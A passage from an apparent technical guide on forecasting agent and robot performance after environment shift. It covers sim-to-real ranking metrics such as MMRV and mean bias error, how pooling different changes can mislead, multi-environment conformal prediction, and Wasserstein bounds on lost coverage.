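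A similar problem arises when robotics benchmarks use success in simulation to predict success in reality. Many report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of success rates follow a straight line. They often add the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), for which *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) gives the formula. For each policy, one finds the largest difference in real success rate between it and any other policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies.

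Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 75 and 30 per cent of real trials. One simulator swaps the first two in its ranking, and another swaps the last two. Both have a rank correlation of 0.5, but MMRV is 0.03 for the first and 0.30 for the second, which makes the more serious mistake of ranking the 30 per cent policy above the 75 per cent one. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports MMRV beside Pearson's correlation because the correlation doesn't directly measure whether the order is right.

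Neither score detects a constant error. The Veo simulator, which generates video of what a robot would do, ranked eight policies accurately but predicted success rates below the real ones. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case, although the policies compared the same way in simulation as in reality. To detect such errors, *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which simulates a surgical robot, also reports the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success. Positive and negative errors cancel in this average, so a forecaster should report the average absolute error too.

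Yang and colleagues propose two further scores. One uses a distance between distributions to compare the robot's paths in simulation and in reality. The other is the probability that real success exceeds a chosen threshold, given the simulated result. The second is closest to what someone deciding whether to deploy the robot needs, but Yang and colleagues leave measuring it to future experiments.

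### Pooled changes and different agents

Combining several kinds of change can hide a relation that holds within one kind. Among the four weaker drives, crossing time always rises with EMD. In four other versions of the corridor, "forward" moves the robot two cells with probability 0.45, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75 and otherwise leaves it in place. EMD is 0.9 in all four, but the crossing time falls from 11.1 steps to 6.7 as that probability rises. Over all eight changes, the correlation between EMD and crossing time is −0.63, which would suggest that larger shifts help the robot.

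*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gives real examples of averages that hide such differences. The study covers five policies on nine tasks, in three simulators and on a real robot arm. The table shows the rank correlation between simulated and real success for each kind of change.

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Instructions | Unseen objects | Average |
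|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.4 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real robot when the wording of instructions changed, but its ranking was no help when the scene's appearance changed, so its average rank correlation of 0.575 describes neither case. Layout changes did the most harm in VLA-Arena, whereas unseen objects did the most harm on the real robot. But with only five policies, a random order gives a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time, so single entries in the table are weak evidence.

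Pooling policies trained on different amounts of data can also create a correlation. Cowling measured how far the ball lay from the nearest ball position in the training demonstrations. Over ten positions and five amounts of training data, this distance had a rank correlation of −0.65 with success. But policies trained on more demonstrations had both shorter distances and more success. Among policies with the same number of demonstrations, the average correlation was only −0.26, which chance could explain. The correlation was −0.53 with 12 demonstrations and +0.15 with 200, by which point every position had a training example within about a centimetre.

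A curve for one agent may also fail for another. Suppose a second robot in the corridor commands "forward" nine times in ten and "back" otherwise. Its mean speed falls from 0.72 cells per step in training to 0.45 after Change A, so its crossing time rises from 12.5 steps to 20, but the first robot's curve gives 15. When Cowling compared different kinds of policy, those with higher error on unseen demonstrations tended to succeed more often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, and the policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. This was partly because Cowling measured the errors over different lengths of time, but the engineer should still repeat the calibration whenever the agent changes.

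### What an interval can promise

Conformal prediction is a general way to turn a forecast's past errors into an interval. The engineer lists the absolute errors on past cases and finds a margin that about 90 per cent of them don't exceed. The interval is the new forecast plus or minus this margin. It contains the true value at least 90 per cent of the time if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning it could equally well have come at any point in the series.

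Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, treat each environment as one case, because single journeys in a new environment are not exchangeable with journeys in old ones. They leave out one environment at a time, fit the predictor to the rest, and find the margin that covers 90 per cent of the results in the one left out. The final margin is a high quantile of these margins. The interval extends from that margin below the refitted models' lowest prediction to that margin above their highest. At a chosen level of confidence, it covers at least 90 per cent of the results in a new environment.

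This requires many environments. With four, the confidence can't exceed 80 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent takes at least nine. A drive weakened to four different degrees shouldn't count as four environments if the next change may be of another kind. The environments must also be exchangeable, so a set of slippery floors gives no guarantee for a broken wheel. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over possible new environments. Duchi and colleagues show that no method can guarantee coverage for each one without further assumptions.

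The intervals tend to be wide, but a short trial in the new environment can narrow them, as well as serve as an alternative to measuring a distance. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the case where a few results from that environment are already available, again assuming that the groups are exchangeable.

Two papers from 2025 use EMD to limit how much coverage an interval loses when exchangeability fails. Both compare the forecast's errors before and after the change, instead of the environments themselves. In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove that

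lost coverage ≤ √( 2 · L · EMD ),

where L is the highest density of the old errors. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, prove that the loss averaged over all target levels, from 0 to 100 per cent, is at most L · EMD.

Suppose the old errors were spread evenly between 0 and 5 steps, so L is 0.2 and a margin of 4.5 steps covers 90 per cent of cases. After a change, every error is 1 step larger, so EMD is 1. The margin now covers 70 per cent, a loss of 20 points. The first bound allows a loss of up to 63 points. The second limits the average loss across coverage levels to 20 points, close to the true average of 18, but it doesn't guarantee that limit at the 90 per cent level. Total variation between the two sets of errors also bounds the loss at every level, and here it is 0.2, or 20 points. Xu and colleagues object that total variation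 doesn't depend on where the errors differ, while the loss of coverage depends on how many errors move past the margin.

To calculate these bounds, the engineer needs errors from the changed environment, which exist only after a trial. Xu and colleagues also bound the EMD between the errors by a constant times the shift in inputs plus another constant times the shift in outcomes, but these constants are worst-case slopes that the engineer seldom knows. For classifiers, Correia and Louizos replace the missing labels with the lowest and highest error that any label could give, but the resulting bound can be very loose. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, the 2022 paper that introduced ATC, points out that every label-free estimate of accuracy must fail on some shifts.

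Correia and Louizos also measured how much a shift can lower coverage. They tested sets of labels meant to contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time on increasingly damaged photographs. The sets contained it about 79 per cent of the time at the mildest level of damage and 30 per cent at the most severe. They then used their bound to give more weight to old cases that resembled the new ones. With the better of two versions of this method, coverage at the most severe level rose to 84 per cent, but the average set grew from 3 labels to 266. They warn that reweighting can reduce coverage when little or nothing has changed, so the engineer should test for a shift first.

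### The record and the warning signs

The engineer should write down the forecast before the result is known, along with the agent version, the log lengths, the ground distance, any smoothing constants and the baseline forecasts. After 20 forecasts, about 18 of the 90 per cent intervals should have contained the result. If 15 or fewer did, the intervals are probably too narrow, because correct 90 per cent intervals would do this badly only about 4 per cent of the time. The engineer can also add any new kinds of change in the record to the next calibration.

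| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| KL is infinite | One log contains an outcome that the other lacks, or the simulator is deterministic | Find the outcome and what it costs the agent, then use JS or EMD to compare sizes |
| JS is near ln 2 | The environments hardly overlap, or the classifier recognises a timestamp or file format | Remove such features, repeat the comparison on two training logs, and use EMD to see how far the outcomes moved |
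| The distance is within the noise floor | Nothing has changed, the logs are too short, or the policy rarely visits the altered states | Record more whole episodes, repeat the permutation test, and test critical places such as ramps directly |
| A small distance comes with a large drop | The change affects a decisive state, errors accumulate, or the ground distance understates the change | Find where the agent loses reward, calculate δ there, and compare outcomes for the same state and action |
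| A large distance comes with no drop | The policy ignores what changed, or gains and losses cancel | Use a signed or value-weighted measure, and check whether a better policy has become possible |
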